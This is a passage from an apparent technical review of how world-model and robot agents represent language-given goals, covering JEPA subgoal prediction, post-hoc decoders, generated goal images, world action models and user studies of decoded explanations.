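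No image appears in this loss. An encoder can minimize it by outputting the same vector for every image, which makes the next state perfectly predictable but the encoding useless. A reconstruction loss prevents this because a decoder can't redraw different images from one vector. Designers of JEPAs prevent it in other ways, such as freezing a pretrained encoder or adding a loss term that keeps the latent states spread out.

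*VJEPA* (2026) reports, in its survey of earlier work, that planning without reconstruction can match or outperform world models that reconstruct their observations, particularly when rewards are rare or missing. If that holds generally, designers have little reason to build a decoder into the agent, so anyone who wants to see its goals must add one.

### LAGO's subgoals

LAGO is a JEPA that uses DINOv2, a pretrained image encoder, without changing it. DINOv2 divides an image into patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers. In this feature space, a predictor network predicts the next state from the current state and an action. The same network can also take the current state, an instruction and a completion value ρ between 0 and 1, and predict how the scene should look when that fraction of the remaining task is complete.

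A text encoder called EmbeddingGemma converts the instruction into 768 numbers. One small network reduces these to a vector of 64 numbers, and another expands the completion value, a single number, to the same length. LAGO adds these two vectors to a third that marks the job as subgoal prediction and attaches the sum to every image patch before the predictor processes them.

Barbeau and colleagues train the subgoal job on 10,000 demonstrations that come with instructions but no record of the actions. From a demonstration of G frames, numbered from 0, the program picks a starting frame j and a later frame k. The completion value and the loss are

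ρ = (k − j) / (G − 1 − j)

L_subgoal = ‖ ẑ_ρ − z_ρ ‖²

where z_ρ is the DINOv2 encoding of frame k and ẑ_ρ is the prediction. In a demonstration of 41 frames with j = 10 and k = 25, 15 of the remaining 30 steps have passed, so ρ is 0.5. A separate set of 50,000 samples with recorded actions trains the predictor's other job.

LAGO has no modality gap to correct, because the predictor learns which scenes belong to which instruction directly from demonstrations. But it needs demonstrations paired with instructions, whereas GenRL uses recordings without captions.

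The subgoal loss uses squared error, so if half the demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the prediction with the lowest average error is the mean of the two sets of features. That mean may correspond to neither route. GenRL's connector outputs probabilities and can select the more likely option, but LAGO's predictor outputs a single state. The effect may be small in Barbeau and colleagues' experiments because they generated their demonstrations with expert programs, which probably take similar routes in similar situations.

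To act, LAGO predicts five subgoals by default, with completion values of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. It predicts each one from the current state rather than from the previous subgoal, so errors do not accumulate. The planner then samples 300 action sequences, predicts where each leads over ten steps, and compares the predicted states with the subgoals, giving the most weight to the state closest to each subgoal. It refines the 30 best sequences over ten rounds. LAGO re-predicts the subgoals at every planning step, so a decoded row of subgoals may change once the agent has moved.

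### The decoded sequences and their decoder

Barbeau and colleagues print one decoded sequence for each of their four environments:

- In TwoRoom, where a narrow doorway joins two rooms, the instruction is "Place the red dot at position [0.732, 0.500]".
- In Kingdom, a grid world with a knight, four other characters and deadly water, it is "Reach the bottom-right corner".
- In OGBench Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube on a table, it is "Move the cube to position [0.425, -0.100]".
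- In OGBench Scene, where an arm operates a drawer, a window and a cube, it is "Close the drawer".

The decoded subgoals run from low to high completion values, and Barbeau and colleagues describe them as a smooth sequence of intermediate states. A GenRL target covers eight frames of movement, while one row of LAGO's subgoals covers the whole task. In TwoRoom, for example, a viewer can check whether the subgoals lead through the doorway, which a picture of the dot's final position would not show. Barbeau and colleagues show four examples but do not report how often the decoded subgoals are correct.

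They also do not explain how they trained the decoder for these pictures. They describe training a decoder only for LeWM and Temporal Straightening, two other world models they compared with LAGO. For those, they froze the latent states and trained a lightweight network to reconstruct the original pixels from them. They probably trained LAGO's decoder the same way. In any case, its training can't have affected the encoder, because the encoder, DINOv2, stays frozen throughout and neither of LAGO's two losses uses pixels.

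A decoder trained on encodings of real frames may misrepresent a subgoal, because a subgoal is the predictor's estimate of an encoding. If the estimate falls between two real scenes, the decoder has no training example for it. It may output a blur, or a clean picture of a nearby scene that hides the predictor's error.

### Language for a finished world model

LAGO learns language and movement together in one predictor. In *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves*, Strohm, Wagner and colleagues (2026) add language to a world model they have already trained and frozen. Their simulated arena has a small disc, the pusher, that can push coloured objects into coloured zones.

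The added network, the language-goal head, takes the current latent state and a sentence embedding and outputs a latent goal for the planner. It learns from 40,000 simulated scenes, each with six frames showing successive stages of a push. Each stage has its own sentence, such as "Push the red object halfway toward the green zone". The head learns to predict the next stage's latent state from the current frame and the next stage's sentence.

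When the task was only to move the pusher to a named zone, the agent succeeded in 84 per cent of trials, compared with every trial when it was given an actual image of the goal. Strohm and colleagues then swapped the two zones, so that the zone of the wrong colour was where the target usually lies. In all 300 trials, the pusher ended closer to the zone named in the sentence. The head therefore responds to the colour word and has not just learned the usual location.

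Pushing was harder. The agent completed 4 per cent of pushes on both the medium and hard levels when given a single sentence describing the final result, and 25 per cent on both when given one sentence per stage. A planner that had an image of the final result completed 27 per cent on the medium level and 16 per cent on the hard level. The hard level is the more convincing test, because an agent that ignores the goal and always moves in one well-chosen direction solves 20 per cent of medium scenes but none of the hard ones.

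Strohm and colleagues attribute the head's remaining errors to mapping a sentence to a single latent goal, since a sentence describes a set of acceptable states. For example, "The red object is at the green zone" doesn't specify where in the zone the object lies or where the pusher is. The head has to fill in these details, and a decoder would draw them as if they had been in the sentence.

To check the head's output, the researchers compared it with the encodings of rendered frames from each stage, which requires no decoder. In two of three training runs, the nearest frame came from the intended stage in 94 to 100 per cent of pushing queries. In the weakest run, it did so in 76 to 100 per cent. The nearest frame also serves as a sharp picture of the goal, but it has to come from the comparison set, so an unusual goal would still appear as an ordinary scene.

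*FF-JEPA* (2026) adds a network that predicts the next subgoal from the current latent state or a short history of latent states, so the planner needs no goal image. Its preliminary results cover one pushing task. As with LAGO, seeing a subgoal as an image requires a decoder trained for that purpose.

### Built-in and post-hoc decoders

In RIG, Latplan, Director and GenRL, the image decoder's errors train the encoder as well as the decoder. If the latent state lacks a detail, such as the amount of wood in Crafter's inventory, training pushes the encoder to include it. A post-hoc decoder's errors train only the decoder, so it can use only the information the encoder kept.

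Strohm and colleagues show how little information about a scene a latent state can contain. They trained LeWM, a JEPA that learns its encoder from scratch, on their pushing arena, and it succeeded in 3 of 1,200 trials. They then trained a small network to read the pusher's position from the latent state. Its estimates were off by 163 pixels in a frame 512 pixels wide, compared with about 165 for always guessing the average position. Random actions changed only 0.37 per cent of the image per step, so an encoder could ignore every moving body and still achieve a low prediction error.

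A post-hoc decoder trained on those latent states could draw the arena but would have no information about where to put the pusher. Its images would show the fault, but further decoder training would not fix it. Strohm and colleagues fixed it by training the encoder with an extra loss, which requires that the action between two successive latent states can be inferred from them. The position error fell to 8.5 pixels and the success rate rose to 35 per cent. A built-in decoder would also have put some pressure on the encoder to retain the pusher, though small objects also contribute little to pixel error.

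Both kinds of decoder can draw things that the latent state does not contain. The layout in OGBench Scene hardly changes between episodes, so a decoder can learn where the drawer and the window are and draw them there regardless of its input. A clearly drawn drawer therefore doesn't show that the latent goal includes the drawer's location. In Kingdom, every character's position changes between episodes, so if a decoder places the dragon correctly, the information almost certainly came from the latent state.

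A detail may also be present in the target but make no difference to the agent. Director's goals include wall textures because the reconstruction loss forces the latent state to retain them, and the worker reaches the balloons regardless. With a post-hoc decoder, an irrelevant texture in the picture could come from either the target or the decoder's own training, and the picture alone doesn't show which.

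A decoder can also make the opposite error and leave out something the agent uses. LAGO's planner compares all 384 numbers for every patch. The decoder learns to use only those that help it reproduce pixels, and a lightweight decoder may not use all of those. Two subgoals could therefore decode to the same picture but lead the planner to different actions. Director's built-in decoder similarly leaves out velocity, but its training ensured that the latent state holds the visible content in a form this decoder can use.

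A post-hoc decoder also has advantages, since researchers can train one for any latent space without making the agent worse. Good reconstructions are also informative because the encoder wasn't trained to make its states reconstructable. Barbeau and colleagues used their decoders to test whether LeWM and Temporal Straightening capture the layout and content of a scene. Their reconstructions of one unseen image in each of three environments became more accurate as the decoder trained.

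But in OGBench Cube, one of those three environments, LeWM failed every trial at every difficulty level when given an image of the goal. Its latent states held enough information to redraw the scene, yet the planner couldn't use distances between them to move the cube. A good picture from a post-hoc decoder is much better evidence of what the latent state contains than of the agent's ability to act on it.

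Hierarchical designs will make post-hoc decoding harder. *H-JEPA* (2026) trains a separate latent space for each level of planning, and the higher levels keep only what remains predictable over long periods. Decoding the goals at every level would require a separate decoder for each. If a high level has dropped the exact position of a robot's gripper because it can't be predicted that far ahead, a decoder that outputs complete images will still have to draw the gripper in a specific position.

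## What changes when the goal is an image from the start?

GenRL and LAGO turn an instruction into a latent target, which a decoder can draw afterwards. Alternatively, a generative model can first draw an image or video of the desired result, which the policy then takes as input. This lets a person see the same goal image the policy receives, without a decoder that might misdraw it. But the robot then depends on a slow image generator, which may draw a result that no robot could achieve.

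### Imagined and edited goals

An early version of the idea still used a latent goal. Kanu, Dessalene and colleagues (2020), in *Following Instructions by Imagining and Reaching Visual Goals*, trained a simulated robot arm to push pucks around a table. The agent receives an instruction such as "move green puck North of blue puck" as three symbols from a vocabulary of 12. An autoencoder compresses the camera image to six numbers, enough for the positions of the arm and two objects. One network takes these numbers and the instruction and outputs a goal, also six numbers. A second network, trained beforehand with the RIG method, moves the arm towards that goal.

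The policy never receives an image, so the decoded picture is on a side branch here too. But the simulator has each puck's correct final position, which let Kanu and colleagues print decoded goals next to images of the correct result. The agent placed the objects within 2.5 centimetres in 18 per cent of trials with one puck and a landmark, and in 32 per cent with two pucks. A similar agent that set its goals as true coordinates succeeded in 8 and 20 per cent. A simpler network that received the true positions and set no goals succeeded in 31 per cent of trials with two pucks, so goal-setting made little difference in that task.

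*Can Pre-Trained Text-to-Image Models Generate Visual Goals for Reinforcement Learning?* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2023) presents LfVoid, a method that uses a diffusion model to edit a picture of the starting scene into an image of the goal. A diffusion model is an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step. To show a clean table, a user changes the description from a table "with markings on it" to one "with nothing on it". The program copies the layout of the original picture for the first 40 of 50 steps, and the new words take effect in the last ten. Words alone were not enough to move an object, so for those tasks the user also has to mark a box where the object should end up.

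LfVoid uses its edited images to train a classifier that determines the reward, and its policy doesn't take them as input either. For each task, the researchers made 1,024 edited images and trained the classifier to tell them apart from the robot's recent camera images. The more a new camera image resembles the edited ones, according to the classifier, the higher the reward. A person can therefore inspect the goal images before training starts, but can't see which of their features raise the reward.

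Gao and colleagues tested this on three simulated tasks: wiping a stain made of 100 particles, turning a light from red to green, and pushing a cube to a marked spot. They compared LfVoid with ideal goal images they made by hand in the simulator, with images from the off-the-shelf editor InstructPix2Pix, and with a reward that used no goal image, only the similarity between the camera image and the text.

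| Source of the reward | Particles wiped | Light changed | Cube pushed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal goal images | 22.0 | 93% | 30% |
| LfVoid's edited images | 21.3 | 75% | 28% |
| InstructPix2Pix's edited images | 1.7 | 0% | 3% |
| Similarity to the text | 0.0 | 10% | 13% |

InstructPix2Pix often changed the colour of the whole picture. In the pushing task, it sometimes replaced the robot's gripper with a geometric shape and left the cube where it was. A classifier can recognise such images by their colour or by the missing gripper, and in that case moving the cube would not increase the reward. This probably explains the near-zero scores, which were predictable from the images.

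LfVoid's images did almost as well as the ideal ones, although its results for the light varied by 50 points between runs. On real robots, Gao and colleagues checked only that the reward rose during five successful recordings per task, and did not train policies.

LfVoid's image model also made errors. When Gao and colleagues asked for a robot arm picking up a bottle, the model stretched the arm to reach the bottle instead of bending the joints. In other cases it enlarged the object it was moving, altered the background, or failed to connect a word in the prompt with the right object. A viewer will spot a stretched arm immediately but might miss a slightly enlarged cube.

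Image generators have improved greatly since 2023, but they still don't depict physics reliably. *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* (Li, Xu et al., 2026) tested nine models that continue a starting image as a video, using 50 simulated scenes in which one event triggers another. The models were better at putting movement in the right place than at making it unfold correctly. A more detailed description of the future helped them include the right events, but the physical motion remained poor.

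### Subgoal images for robots

Two systems from 2023 generate images and use them to choose a robot's actions. SuSIE, by Black, Nakamoto and colleagues, uses an image-editing model to draw the next subgoal, so a viewer sees only the next stage of the task. UniPi, by Du, Yang and colleagues, generates a video of the task, and a second network infers the actions that connect its frames. The video also shows a viewer the planned route.

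*SAGE* (2025) uses subgoal images for long tasks with several stages. For a familiar task, it retrieves a real photograph of the next stage from a library, and for an unfamiliar one it edits an image. The policy processes the subgoal image with a separate network and moves the robot towards the state it shows. When the policy's successive predicted actions hardly differ, the program treats the subgoal as reached and supplies the next image. A stuck robot might also meet this condition, so a new image doesn't prove that the robot reached the previous subgoal.

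*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot-control model of the same name from the company Physical Intelligence. An instruction such as "open the fridge door" does not specify how the arm should grip the handle, so a separate 14-billion-parameter image generator uses the instruction and the current camera images to draw how the scene should look at the end of that step. It draws up to three views, including those from cameras on the robot's wrists, which show the grip. The program requests new images when the instruction changes or after four seconds.

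The policy received subgoal images in only a quarter of its training examples, because they make the task much easier. Given a picture of the present and one of the near future, the policy only has to infer the movement between them. Some subgoal images were real future frames and others came from the generator, so the policy also learned to act correctly despite the generator's mistakes. This is useful for a robot, but it means there is little reason to expect the policy to reproduce every detail of a subgoal image.

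Ai and colleagues compared the same policy with and without subgoal images. The images helped with unusual requests, such as "pick up the object I would use to eat soup", and with folding laundry on a robot for which they had no folding data. With subgoal images, that robot folded a shirt in 80 per cent of trials. Ten experienced operators, controlling the same robot remotely and folding a shirt with it for the first time, succeeded in 81 per cent. For short new tasks such as wiping a pair of headphones, the policy did about equally well with or without the images.

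π0.7's subgoal images still show only part of what specifies the task. The policy also receives the instruction and labels for the desired speed and quality, none of which has to be visible in the images.

### The case for keeping goals latent

Generating one set of subgoal images for π0.7 takes 1.25 seconds on four high-end graphics processors, while running the policy takes 38 to 127 milliseconds on one. The robot therefore keeps moving while the images are generated, carrying out about 60 commands at 50 per second. When the new images arrive, they show a goal based on the scene before those movements.

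Barbeau and colleagues give the computing time needed to generate images as one reason for keeping LAGO's goals latent. LAGO takes about 11 milliseconds per observation with five subgoals, although it is a much smaller model working on much simpler scenes. None of the comparison methods in their main experiments generates goal images, so they have not measured how the two approaches differ in speed or accuracy on the same task.

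Their other argument is that an image generator works separately from the world model, so it produces goals without having learned how the world model represents the scene. This argument seems weaker than the one about cost, because an encoder can convert a generated image into the world model's latent space.

In one of their tests, Barbeau and colleagues rendered correct images of evenly spaced points along the shortest route, encoded them, and gave the encodings to LAGO's planner in place of its predicted subgoals.

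A flawless image generator would supply those encodings. In TwoRoom, LAGO succeeded in every trial with either kind of subgoal, and in OGBench Cube its own subgoals worked as well as the rendered ones. The rendered subgoals were better only in Kingdom, on routes of about ten steps or more, where the path often bends around water. For the shorter and simpler tasks, perfect goal images would not have raised the success rate, but a viewer could have inspected them without a post-hoc decoder.

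### Do policies use the images they receive?

A policy that takes an image as input still has to encode it. π0.7 resizes each subgoal image to 448 by 448 pixels and passes it through the same vision encoder as the camera images. Training determines which of the resulting numbers affect the robot's movements, so a detail that is obvious to a person looking at the same image may have no effect on the policy.

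Some of the best evidence that π0.7 uses its subgoal images comes from a task that reverses one in its training data. The data included robots moving food from a fridge to a microwave, but Ai and colleagues collected none of the reverse. When they asked the robot to move food from the microwave to the fridge, the subgoal images were critical for success. The instruction was the same with and without the images, so the images must have changed what the robot did. This does not show what the robot would do if the image and the instruction disagreed, for instance if the image showed the gripper holding the wrong container.

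*Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) runs a test of that kind on instructions, keeping the scene the same but changing the object named in the text to another one within reach. In a simulated benchmark, four robot policies still went towards the original object in 86.5 to 98.3 per cent of trials, and towards the newly named one in only 0.5 to 13 per cent. These policies could score well on the original tasks by recognising the scene and largely ignoring the words. A policy with a subgoal image could take the same shortcut whenever the current scene already reveals the task.

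Two studies from September 2026 interfere with the generated future itself. Both examine world action models, which generate a short video of the future together with the robot's actions. The model represents this video as latent frames, so neither study tests a separate subgoal image.

In *What Matters in Designing World Action Models*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered the two blocks of future frames that their policies could read, but left the current frame unchanged. Mixing the future frames with up to 50 per cent noise changed the predicted actions by less than 1 per cent and barely affected the success rate. Swapping the two blocks, so that the later one came first, reduced success by 6 to 11 per cent on familiar tasks, and by 24 to 32 per cent when conditions such as lighting or camera position also changed.

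Tang and colleagues conclude that the policies rely mainly on the order of events in the generated future and tolerate errors in its exact content. The evidence about order is convincing, since reversing it substantially reduced performance. The result for content is harder to interpret, because a frame that is half noise may still show clearly which object the robot should pick up. Replacing that object in the frame with another would be a stronger test.

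In *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*, Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026) asked how much of the video a policy needs. They first compared two versions of a model that differed only in whether the action network could read the future frames. On familiar tasks, the versions succeeded in 97.8 and 96.9 per cent of trials. When the scene, camera or wording changed, the version that could read the future frames succeeded in 67.7 per cent and the other in 53.8 per cent.

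They then stopped the video generator early. It normally takes ten steps to turn random noise into a clear future. After a single step, when the network's input for the future frames was still pure noise, the policy already had almost the whole advantage. The other nine steps added at most 1.8 percentage points in any of four settings. Feeding in zeros instead of noise lowered average success over three tests from 94 to 55 per cent, even after retraining. Zhou and colleagues' explanation is that the video network learned to process noisy frames in its original training, and that the policy uses the internal features the network computes from them.

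The paper's own model, Simple-WAM, therefore leaves out the remaining steps of video generation. It takes 75 milliseconds to produce a series of actions, compared with 287 for the version that generates the full video, and it does better when the scene changes. However, it produces no finished video for a person to inspect. An operator could run the remaining steps to get one, but the policy would not use that video, just as the policy in GenRL does not use a decoded target.

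## What does a decoded goal explain about the agent?

Mazzaglia and colleagues argue that decoding makes it much easier to find a prompt that works. Users can reject a bad wording once they see the decoded image, before training an agent on it and watching what it does.

### How much time a picture saves

GenRL takes up to five hours to train a policy for each prompt, or under three in its data-free mode, where the policy trains only on states that the world model generates. The model-free methods in the comparison, which learn from recordings without a world model, need about seven. A user who tries five bad wordings before finding a good one would therefore spend up to 25 hours training failed policies in GenRL's normal mode, or about 35 hours with a model-free method. Decoding the same five targets requires no policy training.

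In practice, the time saved is smaller. A full run has 50,000 training updates, but Mazzaglia and colleagues report that policies normally stop improving after about 10,000, so someone watching the agent could abandon a bad prompt after about an hour, or roughly half an hour in data-free mode. Training the world model also takes five days, so on a single graphics processor, GenRL becomes faster overall than the model-free methods only after about 60 policies.

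There may also be a faster alternative to training an agent. The researchers computed the VLM embeddings of their recorded clips in advance and stored them with the recordings, so a short program could rank the clips by their similarity to a new sentence and display the best matches. If the best matches for "standing" showed a crouching robot, the user would see the problem almost immediately, without a connector or a decoder. This preview is limited to movements in the recordings, and a policy might find a movement outside them that scores higher. But it is a fairer comparison for decoding than a seven-hour training run, and Mazzaglia and colleagues don't consider it.

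### Finding the right words

The prompts that Mazzaglia and colleagues settled on are often not the obvious ones:

| Body | Task | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot | Run | "spider running fast" |
| Cheetah | Run | "running like a quadruped" |
| Cheetah | Stand upright | "standing like a human" |
| Walker | Sit on its knees | "praying" |
| Walker | Flip | "doing backflips" |
| Stickman | Walk | "robot walk fast clean" |
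| Stickman | Box | "punch" |
| Kitchen arm | Turn on a burner | "the burner becomes red" |

VLMs are generally biased towards human actions, probably because people appear in so much of their training video. The embedding of "running" is therefore close to the embeddings of clips of people running on two legs, so it describes a four-legged robot poorly. Naming a body in the prompt can correct for this. "Spider" suggests several legs and a low trunk, and "like a quadruped" specifies that the cheetah should run on all fours.

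The bias is useful for the walker. "Sitting on the knees" is an unusual phrase, but people often kneel to pray, so "praying" describes the pose.

An agent can walk quickly or slowly, steadily or with flailing limbs, and all of these count as walking. Adding words such as "fast" and "clean" narrows the range of styles. It isn't obvious how a VLM interprets "clean", and decoding the goal would be a good way to find out.

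Mazzaglia and colleagues list the prompts they say they tuned for InternVideo2, but they don't report which wordings they rejected, what those looked like when decoded, or whether they used decodings to choose between wordings. Their list is evidence that wording matters, but not that the decoded images helped them find the right wording.

Decoding both "running" and "spider running fast" for the four-legged robot could supply the missing evidence. If the first video showed the robot rearing up on two legs and the second showed it running level, the videos would explain why the first wording fails. If both videos looked the same but the resulting policies scored differently, the videos would leave out whatever caused the difference. The effect of "fast" would be harder to judge than a pose, because the viewer would have to compare how far the legs travel in eight frames.

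A single decoding can also suggest a distinction that the system doesn't make. InternVideo2 is poor at telling forward flips from backward ones, so Mazzaglia and colleagues accept either direction in the flipping tasks. A user who typed "doing backflips" and saw a backflip might conclude that the system had processed the direction correctly. To check, they would need to decode "doing forward flips" as well. If that also produced a backflip, the first image would have been right by luck.

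The tuned prompts also mostly improved results with SigLIP, another VLM, which the researchers used to reward the agent directly, without a connector or latent target. Good wording therefore seems to depend partly on traits that VLMs share, and a prompt chosen by looking at GenRL's decoded images might also help an agent that doesn't produce any.

### Explaining a weak score

A decoding can also suggest why an agent does badly at a task. On the 14 tasks covered by its training recordings, GenRL scored 0.80 overall, and the next best method, WM-CLIP, scored 0.70. But other methods scored higher than GenRL on two kitchen tasks. GenRL scored 0.62 for turning on the burner, where WM-CLIP scored 0.78, and 0.46 for switching on the light, where a model-free method using SigLIP scored 0.59.

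Mazzaglia and colleagues attribute such results to the slight motion in GenRL's targets for static tasks. When the task is to turn on a burner, nothing needs to move once the burner is red. If the target sequence shows the arm drifting, a policy that holds the arm still matches it less closely than one that keeps drifting. Anyone who decoded the target could see this motion before training.

The picture can show that the target moves, but not that the movement lowers the score. Opening the microwave and sliding the cabinet also end in a motionless scene, and GenRL scored 0.97 and 1.00 on them. It scored 1.02 for the standing walker and 0.97 for the standing four-legged robot, so moving targets don't harm every static task. The shortfalls on the burner and the light are also uncertain, because the burner gap is less than twice its standard error and the light gap is smaller than its own. Shortening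 the target to a single state for static prompts would have tested whether the movement lowers the score.

Another possibility is that the target barely records whether the burner and the light are on, because they occupy only a small part of a 64-by-64-pixel image. If the burner in the decoded target isn't red, the drifting arm is probably not the main problem.

The unusual kitchen prompts mentioned earlier, such as "moving to the left" and "swan pose", decode sensibly, so a general failure to convert language into arm positions can't explain why new kitchen tasks are hard to find. "Staying still" also decodes sensibly. If the arm in that video is motionless, the connector can produce a static target, and the drift in other targets may depend on their wording. A user could then try adding "staying still" to a prompt for a static pose.

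### The request and the action

In all these examples, the decoding shows how the system interpreted the prompt. People who watch an agent often want to know instead why it has just taken a particular action.

*Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) adopts the social theorist Jon Elster's definition of explaining something as citing an earlier event that caused it. GenRL's latent target meets that standard for the policy as a whole, because the target determined the reward, and the reward shaped the policy. But once trained, the policy takes only the current state as input and no longer uses the target.

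Suppose the walker has to stand on one foot and begins by taking two steps backwards. It may be recovering its balance, repeating a movement that happened to precede success in training, or collecting reward in some unintended way. The decoded target shows the same one-footed pose in each case.

The goal affects actions more directly in Director, where the worker receives it as an input at every step, so a different goal can change the next action. The link is more direct still in LAGO, which chooses the series of actions whose predicted states come closest to the subgoals. A researcher could also decode the predicted states of a rejected series and compare them with those of the chosen one, but decoded goals alone don't allow this comparison in either system.

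Some researchers design explanations to answer questions about an agent's actions. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019) presents a method that learns a model of which variables influence which others, and uses it to answer "why" and "why not" questions about an agent playing the strategy game StarCraft II. In a study with 120 participants, these explanations did better than two alternatives. A decoded goal does not contain a causal model of this kind.

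Pictures of an agent's predictions can help locate the source of a failure. *GreenWAM* (2026) describes a world action model and shows its predicted frames beneath the real ones. In one failed episode, the robot left a set of blocks in the wrong order, and the predicted frames already showed that order. The model had predicted the outcome correctly, so the error lay in choosing it. In another failure, under altered scene conditions, the predicted scene differed from what happened, which suggests a prediction error. An engineer would repair these two faults differently. But the pictures don't explain why the policy chose the wrong order, and two selected episodes can't establish how often this kind of diagnosis works.

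Even a correct interpretation of the prompt may not explain what the robot does. In *Same Goal, Different Words*, Abbas, Seraj and colleagues (2026) gave three world action models pairs of equivalent instructions in simulation. In one pair, the first instruction was to move a mustard bottle "so that the mustard bottle is to the right of the raisin box", and the second was to move it so that the box is to the left of the bottle. The first wording led to a stable placement in 20 of 24 trials and the second in only two. Across all the goals tested, wordings that began with the object to be moved did better by an average of 12.2 percentage points.

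Abbas and colleagues also separately tested the language models inside these systems by asking them what each instruction required. FLUX 3 Action's language model interpreted the second mustard instruction as meaning that the bottle should go on the left, an error consistent with the robot's failure. Cosmos3 Nano's language model answered correctly for all ten goals in both wordings when given only text, and was about 90 per cent correct on the harder wording when also given images. Yet Cosmos3 Nano, like the other two systems, placed objects less successfully with the harder wording. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that their language tests don't establish what caused the robots' failures. A decoded target would have the same limitation, because it also covers only the step from words to goal.

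### Describing plans in sentences

*Translating Latent State World Model Representations into Natural Language* (Barker and Leonetti, 2026) presents Somniloquy, which puts an agent's latent states into words instead of pictures. Somniloquy adds a translator to the world-model agent DreamerV3. The policy and the world model first produce a plan, a sequence of 16 predicted latent states. The translator, a network of the type used to translate between languages, then converts the plan into a description.

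To train the translator, Barker and Leonetti wrote a program called a narrator for each simulated environment. The narrator uses the simulator's record of where everything is to describe what happened in a recorded sequence. The translator learns to produce the same description from the latent states, and after training it no longer needs the simulator's record.

The descriptions cover the expected state of the world as well as the actions. If a household robot announced only that it would wipe the table, its owner wouldn't know whether the robot expected to find anything there, or what it would do with anything it found. Barker and Leonetti distinguish this kind of translation, which conveys what the agent plans, from an explanation, which would also convey why. By that distinction, a decoded goal is also a translation.

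Somniloquy's sentences describe a later stage than GenRL's decodings. Somniloquy needs a policy to produce the plan, but its sentence describes what the agent is about to do. The sentence is also limited to what the narrator mentions, so if the narrator never mentions spilled wine, the spill will be missing from the sentence. An image decoder might draw the spill even if nobody had thought of it.

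Barker and Leonetti checked translations by carrying out the plan in the simulator, having the narrator describe the result, and comparing that description with the translation. They scored the match with BLEU-4, which ranges from 0 to 1 based on how many sequences of up to four words the texts share. They tested Crafter and a simulated kitchen, with five training runs and 15 episodes at each evaluation. They plot the scores over the course of training and report that they were consistently high in Crafter but lower and more variable in the kitchen.

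These results are encouraging but probably overstate how well the method works. Each Crafter run used the same map in every episode, and a rule-based narrator is likely to reuse the same phrases. A translation that names the wrong object in an otherwise correct description would still share many words with the narrator's text. Barker and Leonetti also acknowledge that a mismatch between the two texts has two possible explanations. The translator may have misdescribed the plan, or it may have correctly described a plan for which the world model predicted the wrong outcome.

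For an environment with random events, they used a grid world where teleporters send the agent to one of several places. They translated 30 plans from each starting state and compared how often the sentences named each outcome with its true probability. The measure was the total variation distance:

TVD = ½ Σ | p(outcome) − p̂(outcome) |

where p is the true probability and p̂ is the share of the sentences. If a teleporter leads to two places with equal probability and 18 of the 30 sentences name the first, the distance is ½(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. A perfect match would give 0. Barker and Leonetti judge that the sentences captured the true probabilities "somewhat accurately".

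Somniloquy can also use its sentences to compute a reward. A user supplies a goal, such as reaching the red key, and the agent receives a reward of 1 at the first predicted state where the translation of the plan so far contains the goal phrase. For each of four goals, the trained policy succeeded every time after 100 training updates. Policies trained with two other reward methods reached the same success rate. One of those methods always gave the reward at the plan's last state, even if the agent had reached the goal earlier, and the training curves show that this hindered learning.

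In this use, the text that determines the reward is also text a person can read. If the translator wrongly reports that the agent has reached the key, the agent is rewarded, and a reader can find the mistake in the report. In GenRL, a mistake in the final image doesn't affect the reward, so the image is a less direct check on what the policy is learning.

### Do such pictures help people?

Mazzaglia and colleagues report no user study and no measurement of whether decoding speeds up prompt tuning. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence, but it used decoded images differently, to show people what an agent's surroundings would have had to look like for it to act as they wanted.

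The method adds a reverse world model to DreamerV3. The user names the action they would have preferred, and the ordinary world model predicts the state this action would lead to. The reverse model, trained on the same recordings in reverse order, then predicts a state that could have come before it, and a decoder turns this state into an image. If the agent walked past a stove that someone had moved, the image might show the stove in its old place.

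Singh and colleagues recruited 70 people online and assigned them at random to two groups. Everyone watched videos of an agent failing to make coffee in a version of Crafter with made-up recipes, and saw four snapshots from each attempt. The 37 people in the explanation group also saw a decoded image of the expected surroundings next to each snapshot. Participants then had to identify what the researchers had changed by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it. A random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

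| Change to the surroundings | Correct with images | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Non-essential object removed | 27% | 3% |
| Essential object moved | 86% | 33% |
| Essential object obstructed | 62% | 27% |
| Essential object removed | 84% | 42% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

The explanation group also reported greater satisfaction, more trust in the system and less mental effort. Both groups took about three and a half minutes per case, with no significant difference.

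This is a large effect, but the design favoured the images. Singh and colleagues trained each agent in one unchanging environment so that it would fail when something moved. The model that produced the decoded images had therefore seen only the original layout. Participants given these images could compare them with the snapshot and look for the difference, while the other group never saw the original layout. An ordinary photograph of the scene before the change might have helped just as much. The study shows that non-experts can use decoded images to find a change in the environment, which is different from learning how the policy makes decisions.

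Other studies of explanations for reinforcement learning have had mixed results. *ACTER* (2024) generated alternative sequences of actions that would have prevented a failure, and showed them to people alongside examples of car crashes in a driving simulation. These explanations did not help non-experts diagnose or correct the failures. The participants had to follow long chains of events, whereas Singh and colleagues' participants compared pairs of still images. Interpreting GenRL's eight-frame targets is more like comparing still images when the prompt describes a pose, and perhaps more like following a long chain of events when it describes a complicated movement.

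In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022) asked people to predict what an agent would do, a measure that would suit GenRL's claim better. Participants predicted more accurately with explanations of how different sources of reward influenced the agent than with other standard kinds of explanation. A similar test could show one group a decoded prompt and another group only the words, then ask both to predict the trained policy's behaviour. The words alone might be enough for a familiar request such as "standing", so the test would need prompts whose effect is hard to guess, such as "robot walk fast clean".

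## When does the decoded picture misrepresent the target?

The decoded picture may not match the latent target, although anyone who uses it to choose a prompt or diagnose a failure assumes that it does. The picture can lack a detail that matters, include one that the decoder added, show only one of several possibilities the model allowed for, or fail to show information that affects the agent's behaviour.

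### Small objects and the reconstruction loss

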